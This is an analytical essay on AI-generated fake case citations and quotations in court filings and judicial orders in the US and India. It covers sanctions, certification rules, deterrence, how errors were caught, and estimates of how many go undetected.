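Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers observed that Renfer's legal contentions were valid, even though the quotations supporting them were not. A judge who knew the law might have accepted the argument without opening the cases, so the fabricated quotations could also easily have gone undetected for this reason. In *Withers*, one lawyer similarly stressed that her statements of law were correct. Aycock gave her no credit for this, quoting another judge who had called such an outcome "a stroke of pure luck".

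The brief in *Noland* looked well researched, but nobody had done the research, and its argument was as bad as its quotations. It quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* to support a rule against repeated motions for summary judgment (requests to decide a case without a trial). *Schimmel* never mentions summary judgment, and a California Supreme Court decision directly contradicts the brief's position.

In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, Mixon, the court's managing attorney, writes that Noland's lawyer used ChatGPT to improve the brief and then tried to check it with Claude, Gemini and Grok. Checkers that open the cited opinions catch most altered quotations in tests, so Mixon goes too far in concluding that AI cannot verify AI. The chatbots probably judged the brief without comparing it with the opinions, in which case three more chatbots would have added little.

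Lawyers can remove fabricated quotations or cases from a filing and still leave in the claims they were meant to support. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a case in Vaquill's analysis, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported, and the court called it a cover-up. Software that tests only whether cases and quotations exist would have found fewer problems in both corrected filings than in the originals.

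### How courts respond

Vaquill found monetary penalties in only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, in *Couvrette*. These amounts mix fines with orders to pay the other side's fees, so they don't measure how much opponents recover.

Courts can also suspend lawyers, remove them from a case, refer them to the bodies that license them, or let them off with a correction. Judges often explain the choice by how the lawyer behaved after somebody raised the problem.

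| Case | What the lawyer did when the problem arose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Simmons* | Reported the fake cases herself | Permission to file a corrected document |
| *Noland* | Expressed remorse, but called the errors "isolated" | $10,000 and a report to the state bar |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* | Was not forthcoming | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* | Two lawyers defended the errors as typos | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |
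| *People v. Crabill* | Stayed silent, then falsely blamed an intern | Suspension, with 90 days served |
| *Fivehouse* | Blamed an unfinished draft and did not mention AI | Public reprimand |

Honesty clearly helps, but penalties don't always rise with dishonesty. Renfer admitted using AI only when Judge Numbers questioned him about each error at a hearing. The judge found that he had acted knowingly but did not fine him, because he had already lost his job and much of his reputation. Noland's lawyer paid $10,000, although the court accepted that he had not meant to deceive it.

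Dismissal is the harshest response for the client. The court in *Noland* wrote that it could have dismissed the appeal, but it decided the case on the merits, partly because nothing suggested that Noland knew what her lawyer had done. Self-represented litigants can't benefit from that reasoning because they have no lawyer. In *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, one of the earliest entries in Charlotin's database, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and ordered the litigant to pay the other side's fees.

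This is part of a wider concern that penalties fall hardest on people who cannot afford commercial databases. Free tools weaken the objection somewhat. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes several from the Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener. Lack of access also cannot excuse a government lawyer who never opened the opinions he quoted. But free databases have gaps, and a litigant who does not know that AI can invent cases has no reason to search them. Courts could let self-represented litigants withdraw or replace a suspect citation before considering a penalty, and treat a second offence more severely.

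Some courts, like Florida's, now want an explicit promise that somebody has checked the filing. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, imposed a two-year certification requirement on the firm in *Lnu*, according to Vaquill. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule for everyone but decided against it.

A certificate may warn people who do not know that chatbots invent cases. It does less for lawyers, who already vouch for a filing when they sign it. In *Withers*, one local lawyer let his colleague sign his name to filings he had not read, and she could presumably have done the same with a certificate. Pfefferkorn suggests requiring certificates in every court but expects some lawyers to sign them and file fabrications anyway. A certificate would be more useful if it named the person who opened each source and stated whether the source supports the argument.

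### Do the penalties deter anyone?

The number of lawyers caught kept rising after the first penalties. By Vaquill's count, American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training sessions and warnings from judges.

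Many more lawyers started using AI over the same years, so these figures do not prove that penalties failed. Better models, rather than penalties, may explain the more recent fall in Charlotin's worldwide count. A better test would compare similar courts before and after only some of them adopted tougher penalties.

The records of individual lawyers provide some evidence that embarrassment alone does not prevent repeat fabrications. Kathleen Wilson, one of the lawyers in *Withers*, apologised to Aycock at the hearing in January 2026. In March she filed two documents with AI fabrications in a Louisiana bankruptcy case. Aycock did not fine her until June, so this shows only that a warning failed. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case, including one with four in 30 days, but some may have filed all their bad briefs before any court reacted.

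Office policies have failed too. The other lawyer who used AI in *Withers* was a partner at a firm whose policy required her to verify the AI's output. The lawyer in Brinsa's account chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

The usual fines are probably too small to change behaviour by themselves. In the earlier example, looking up 20 cases costs $500 of a lawyer's time. A $3,000 fine outweighs the $500 saved by not checking only if the chance of paying it is above one in six. Only 27 percent of the American entries involving lawyers record a dollar amount, so for a lawyer who thought only about money, checking would be worthwhile only if the chance of ending up in the database were above 62 percent.

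Lawyers risk losing much more than the fine, as Renfer did. Numbers nevertheless urged courts to move beyond reprimands to "more punitive sanctions". These might persuade lawyers who knowingly skip the check to do it, but they will have little effect on self-represented litigants, the larger group in the database, because most of them have probably never read a sanctions order.

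## Cases in which a fabrication reached the decision-maker

A fabrication does more damage when it gets past the other side and into a judge's decision, but few such cases are known. In August 2025, four of the nearly 250 cases in Charlotin's database involved judges' own rulings, according to The Washington Times (2025). At least two more came to light in 2026.

### Orders that one side drafted

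American judges often ask the winning side to draft an order, which the judge can edit before signing. This saves time, but a fabrication in the winner's brief can then pass straight into the ruling.

In July 2022, a Georgia court granted Sufyan Esaam a divorce from Nimat Shahid, whom he had notified only by publishing a notice. Shahid asked the court in October 2023 to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response citing seven cases, none of which seem to exist. The trial court relied on two of them in its order refusing to reopen the case. The Georgia Court of Appeals later overturned the order, which it said Lynch had apparently drafted herself (*Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins 2025).

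Another of the seven was called *Reynolds v. Reynolds*. A real Georgia decision, which Shahid cited in her appeal, has the same name, so a clerk who searched for the name alone would have found a case. Nobody seems to have looked up the citations before the judge signed.

In *Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam*, a Georgia trial court issued an order that cited two fake cases. Shahid pointed them out when she applied to the Court of Appeals of Georgia for permission to appeal, which it granted on July 18, 2024. Esaam's lawyer, Lynch, ignored the point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. On June 30, 2025, the appeals court vacated the order, which had stood for at least 11 months, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and ordered Lynch to pay Shahid $2,500.

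Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the original hearing, and without one an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The invented cases helped her because they were enough to rebut that presumption. But the judges also concluded that they could not meaningfully review the merits. Almost three years after the divorce, Shahid still had no valid ruling on whether Esaam had looked for her properly.

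Less than eleven weeks after that decision, another Georgia court issued a similar order in a murder case. Hannah Payne, sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years, had asked for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to draft the state's briefs and a proposed order, and did not verify the citations. Law&Crime reports that her proposed order was 37 pages long and the one the judge issued on September 12, 2025, was 33. Somebody had evidently revised the draft without removing the false citations.

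The Georgia Supreme Court's justices questioned Leslie about the bad citations at a hearing on March 18, 2026. She said she did not believe they had been in the version she submitted. Nine days later she admitted using AI and identified twelve bad citations in her trial court briefs, beyond the nine the justices had listed. Land (2026), in *Payne v. State*, complains of the time the court spent on "the discovery of this misconduct", which suggests that the justices found the problem themselves, without Payne's lawyer raising it.

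On May 5, 2026, the court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months. It also vacated the order, which had stood for almost eight months, and barred lawyers for either side from drafting its replacement. It did not decide whether Payne should get a new trial.

### A special master who looked up the cases

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case in California, invented legal authorities nearly ended up in an order. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to rule on disputes over evidence, including whether State Farm could withhold internal documents as privileged. Trent Copeland, a lawyer for the plaintiff, Jacquelyn Lacey, used AI tools to produce an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, K&L Gates. They put its research into a brief without checking it or knowing that it came from AI.

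Wilner received the brief around noon on April 14, 2025. He went to Westlaw to read the authorities that seemed to support Lacey most strongly. He could not find *Booth v. Allstate*. *National Steel Products* was a real case but did not contain the long passage the brief quoted. He asked the lawyers about both that afternoon, and about two hours later they sent a revised brief that dropped the two errors but kept about six others.

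One of the corrections was also poor. The brief had cited *Booth* for a statement about how California courts treat insurers. The lawyers kept the statement and replaced *Booth* with an Arizona Supreme Court decision.

In his 2025 sanctions order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, Wilner wrote that the authorities cited by Lacey's lawyers had persuaded or at least intrigued him, and that he had almost included them in an order. He found that about nine of the 27 citations were wrong and that at least two of the authorities did not exist. He learned of the AI use only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath. He refused to consider Lacey's briefs, denied her request for the documents, and ordered the two firms to pay State Farm $31,100.

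State Farm could not have warned Wilner in time, because both sides submitted their briefs at the same time. He caught the first two errors because he was curious about the authorities that would have mattered most, but he missed the others on his first reading. If the AI tools had invented only minor authorities, he might never have looked them up.

### Drafts from the judge's own office

A fabrication that starts in the judge's office is harder for the parties to stop, because they first see it in the ruling. This happened twice in American federal courts in the summer of 2025.

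In New Jersey, shareholders sued the drug company CorMedix, alleging that it had misled them, and on June 30 Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss the case. On July 22, Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for the company, wrote to him about a series of errors in the opinion. In an excerpt that The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) published, Lichtman identifies three cited cases in which other courts had dismissed the claims, although Neals's opinion reported the opposite. He also objects to quotations that do not appear in the decisions cited for them. Grassley (2025) notes that, according to the defendants, the opinion also attributed to them words they had never used. Neals withdrew the opinion on July 23.

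In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes on July 20. MeriTalk reported that his order named people who were not parties to the case, misquoted the law, and referred to declarations (written testimony) from four people who had nothing to do with the case. The state's lawyers asked him to clarify the order, and he replaced it on July 23. He later called the errors "clerical".

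The judges gave fuller explanations in October, after Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, although his office had a spoken rule against it. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from documents in the case file.

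Both judges wrote that drafts normally go through several rounds of review, including citation-checking software, but that these early drafts had skipped that review. Neither explained how an unreviewed draft became an official ruling. The two letters share some wording, including the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed," so they are not fully independent accounts.

Neals has since put his ban on AI in writing. This may help, but the intern had already broken both his spoken rule and the law school's policy. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft, and his staff attach printed copies of all cited cases. The printed cases would not have revealed the errors MeriTalk lists, since none involved case law. The second clerk could catch those errors only by comparing the draft with the statute and the case file.

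### Two decisions from India

In 2018, Anand Nadathur transferred assets worth about 6.7 billion rupees, mostly partnership interests, to the Buckeye Trust. A tax officer accepted the trust's return, which declared no taxable income, but a more senior official ordered a new assessment because he believed the transfer was taxable. The trust appealed to the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal in Bengaluru, which ruled against it on December 30, 2024. *Did Hallucinating AI Mess With a Tax Tribunal Order?* (Singh, 2025) reports that the tribunal's order cited three Supreme Court judgments and one Madras High Court judgment that do not exist.

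Eight days later, the tribunal withdrew the order on its own initiative. Yadav and Maharishi (2025), in *Buckeye Trust v. PCIT*, gave only "inadvertent errors" as the reason, so the suspicion that somebody had used AI remains unproven. The withdrawal also cancelled a broad ruling that partnership interests count as "shares" under the tax law. The tribunal had reached that ruling partly by reading "and" in the law as "or".

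The same judicial member then planned to rehear the appeal, so the trust, fearing bias, went to the Karnataka High Court. According to Nagaprasanna (2025) in *Buckeye Trust v. Registrar, ITAT*, the tribunal's president moved the appeal to other members.

The new members also ruled against the trust on February 12, 2026, more than 13 months after the first decision. They did so on the narrower ground that the tax officer had not made the necessary enquiries. Dubey (2026), in *Buckeye Trust v. PCIT-2*, wrote that they had not commented on the merits and that the trust could still argue its case in the new assessment. But in the same order they agreed with the senior official that the trust was not solely for Nadathur's relatives, which is one of the main points in dispute. The trust may therefore find it hard to get a fresh hearing on that point.

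In the second case, a trial court in Andhra Pradesh relied on four precedents that do not exist. The losing side pointed this out to the state's High Court. The High Court recognised that the citations were AI-generated but upheld the ruling, according to The Federal's *Indian courts have an AI problem*. Verdictum quotes the High Court's advice that trial courts using AI stay vigilant.

The losing side then went to the Supreme Court of India, which heard them on February 27, 2026, in *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026). LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct* reports that the judges described reliance on fake judgments as misconduct. They also stopped the trial court from acting on a report by a lawyer it had appointed, until they decide the case.

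### What the cases have in common

| Case | Where the fabrication came from | Who noticed | How long it stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shahid* | Apparently the winning side's draft order | The losing party | At least 11 months |
| *Payne* | The winning side's draft order | Apparently the state supreme court | Almost 8 months |
| *Lacey* | A brief | The special master | It never got into an order |
| *CorMedix* | The judge's intern | The losing party's lawyers | 23 days |
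| Mississippi order | The judge's law clerk | The losing party's lawyers | 3 days |
| *Buckeye Trust* | Unknown | Apparently the tribunal | 8 days |
| *Gummadi Usha Rani* | Apparently the trial court | The losing party | Unclear |

In five of the seven cases, checking whether the cited sources existed would have exposed at least one fabrication. The reported errors in *CorMedix* concerned real decisions, so someone had to read those decisions to find the errors. Finding the errors in the Mississippi order required comparing it with the case file.

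Proposed orders are risky partly because the judge has already accepted the argument. In *Shahid* and *Payne*, the same false citations appeared first in the winning side's brief and then in its proposed order. A judge who vaguely remembers a case from the brief may feel it needs no further checking, although both documents came from the same lawyer.

A brief normally goes to an opponent who wants to find its mistakes, but an opponent can check a ruling drafted in a judge's own office only after it has taken effect. Before then, the clerk's draft goes to colleagues who share the clerk's workload and want to finish the ruling.

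Heavy caseloads probably contribute, but these cases provide little evidence that they do. Wingate mentioned his "very busy docket" without blaming it for the error. The other documents describe skipped checks but not how much time anyone had for them.

The role of unrepresented opponents is also hard to establish. *Trial Court Decides Case Based On AI-Hallucinated Caselaw* (Willison, 2025) quotes the legal journalist Joe Patrice, who had expected a poor litigant without a lawyer to miss a fake case and a busy judge to sign the other side's order. *Shahid* fits only part of that description, since Shahid did find the fake cases. But if a litigant misses them and nobody else looks, the case never becomes known.

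### The harm to the parties and to later cases

The most direct harm is that somebody loses because of law that does not exist, then has to spend money or time getting the decision corrected. Lynch's $2,500 penalty was the most the court could impose. At the $300 an hour assumed earlier, it would cover just over eight hours of a lawyer's work, and a full appeal usually takes much longer. Payne had to wait, because the court could not consider her arguments until a trial judge had written a new order.

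Penalties for a lawyer's mistake can also hurt the client. Wilner accepted that Lacey was not at fault, but she still lost her chance to get the documents. Her lawyers bore only the financial penalty.

Errors in a ruling can enter other cases before the ruling is withdrawn. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that within about three weeks, one side in another securities lawsuit had cited Neals's opinion as additional authority. Lawyers in that case noticed the errors too. A trial court's opinion does not bind other judges, but it can persuade them, and most judges would reasonably trust a federal court's account of what earlier cases decided. If nobody had objected, a second judge could have repeated the three reversed outcomes and cited Neals for them.

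Neals and Wingate both removed their faulty rulings from public view so that nobody would cite them. This makes sense, but it makes it harder for outsiders to see what went wrong. Wingate refused a request from Mississippi's attorney general, Lynn Fitch, to restore the original, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025). The original stayed public because Fitch had included a copy in her own filing, The Washington Times reported. A court could avoid such a dispute by leaving the ruling in the record with "withdrawn" marked on every page.

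Fabrications also defeat the purpose of giving reasons. A judge's reasons let the losing side see why it lost and decide whether to appeal, and they let a higher court check the decision. In *Shahid*, the appeals court could not check the decision because the stated legal basis was invented. Dubey made the general point that "reasoning is the heart of an order, without which the Order is lifeless" when he criticised the tax officer's one-paragraph assessment of the Buckeye Trust.

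Sometimes the result stays the same after the correction. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals again refused to dismiss the *CorMedix* lawsuit when he issued a new opinion in late August. He may have been going to reach that conclusion even without the false quotations, or he may have been less willing to change a result he had already announced. The new opinion can be judged on its own reasons, but it cannot show which of these happened. If he would have reached the same conclusion anyway, the original citations were not the real basis for his decision, even if the result was right.

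The High Court in Andhra Pradesh had a defensible argument for upholding the trial court's ruling. A decision can be right even if the judge supports it badly, and starting again costs both sides money. But the losing side was entitled to a first decision based on real law and then a review. Because the High Court supplied its own reasons, the losing side got only one proper hearing. Sending the case back, as the Georgia courts did, takes longer but protects the right to both the decision and the review.

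### Do appeals and publicity correct the errors?

Courts withdrew or vacated five of the six faulty rulings, and the sixth, the Andhra Pradesh ruling, went to the Supreme Court. Somebody noticed the fabrication in all six cases, so they can show how correction works after that, but not how often faulty rulings are corrected.

The quickest corrections came without an appeal. Neals withdrew his opinion one day after Lichtman's letter, and Wingate replaced his order within three days of issuing it. The Buckeye Trust's tribunal acted on its own within eight days, well before the newspaper report. The two Georgia appeals took much longer, and neither was certain to succeed. Shahid needed the court's permission to appeal. Payne's arguments reached the state's highest court, but the order might have survived if the justices had not checked its citations. A losing party who finds a fake case should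 therefore first tell the judge who relied on it, as long as this leaves time to appeal.

Reporting an error to the judge who made it has a weakness, because that judge decides how much to reveal. Lichtman's letter did not mention AI, and Wingate refused to explain his errors when first asked. The public got the full accounts only because a senator took an interest, which will not happen in most divorces or small property disputes.

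Publicity did lead to some changes. Eleven days after the *Shahid* decision, a judge in Fulton County, Georgia, began to require a certification from lawyers and self-represented litigants (Schwall (2025), *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations*). The requirement covers proposed orders as well as briefs, but it applied only to his own cases, and Leslie worked in another county. Another judge in the same court issued a similar requirement more than a year later, in July 2026 (Emadi (2026), in a standing order with the same title).

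The order in *Payne* came from the same state as *Shahid* and had the same weakness, even though news of *Shahid* had already spread. This shows that a published warning from an appeals court was not enough to make every trial court in the state look up the citations in an order before signing it. Publicity may still have had some effect, since other judges may have started to check draft orders without anyone knowing. The Georgia Supreme Court has now repeated the warning and specifically urged judges to assume that AI may have helped write a proposed order.

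### How many go unnoticed

As with fabricated filings, the known cases cannot show how many go undetected. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it had heard of judges acting on AI-related problems in filings but did not systematically track them nationally. It collects data on sanctions against lawyers only in bankruptcy cases, and those data would not cover errors by judges.

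The known cases also give a distorted picture of who is affected. Suppose that 1,000 rulings rely on invented authorities, half of them against parties with good lawyers and half against self-represented litigants. If the first group notices half of the fabrications and the second notices 5 percent, the results are as follows (all of these numbers are invented):

| Losing party | Tainted rulings | Noticed | Unnoticed |
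|---|---|---|---|
| Has good lawyers | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Self-represented | 500 | 25 | 475 |
| Total | 1,000 | 275 | 725 |

A drug company, a state government and a trust with billions of rupees at stake are the kind of parties that would notice a fabrication. If parties with good lawyers were the victims in half of all cases, and their cases were ten times as likely to be discovered as the rest, they would make up 91 percent of the known cases. The scarcity of self-represented litigants among the known victims is therefore no evidence that they are safe.

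A court system could estimate how many of its orders cite invented authorities by checking a random sample. If staff checked every authority in 300 orders and found none invented, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of orders contained one. With ten authorities per order and five minutes for each, checking that the authorities exist would take 250 hours. Checking whether the orders misrepresent them would take far longer. In a system that issues 100,000 orders a year, a rate just under 1 percent would still mean almost 1,000 orders with invented authorities.

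The sample should include unpublished orders and administrative decisions, such as refusals of visas or disability benefits, because outsiders are least likely to see them. The Buckeye Trust's dispute began with a decision by tax officials, but it reached a tribunal that published its orders, and the trust had professional help. Somebody who is refused a benefit usually receives a private letter and may have no lawyer. They may well notice if the letter describes a medical report that does not exist, because it is about their own life, but if it cites an invented rule or court decision, they will probably assume the official knows the law.
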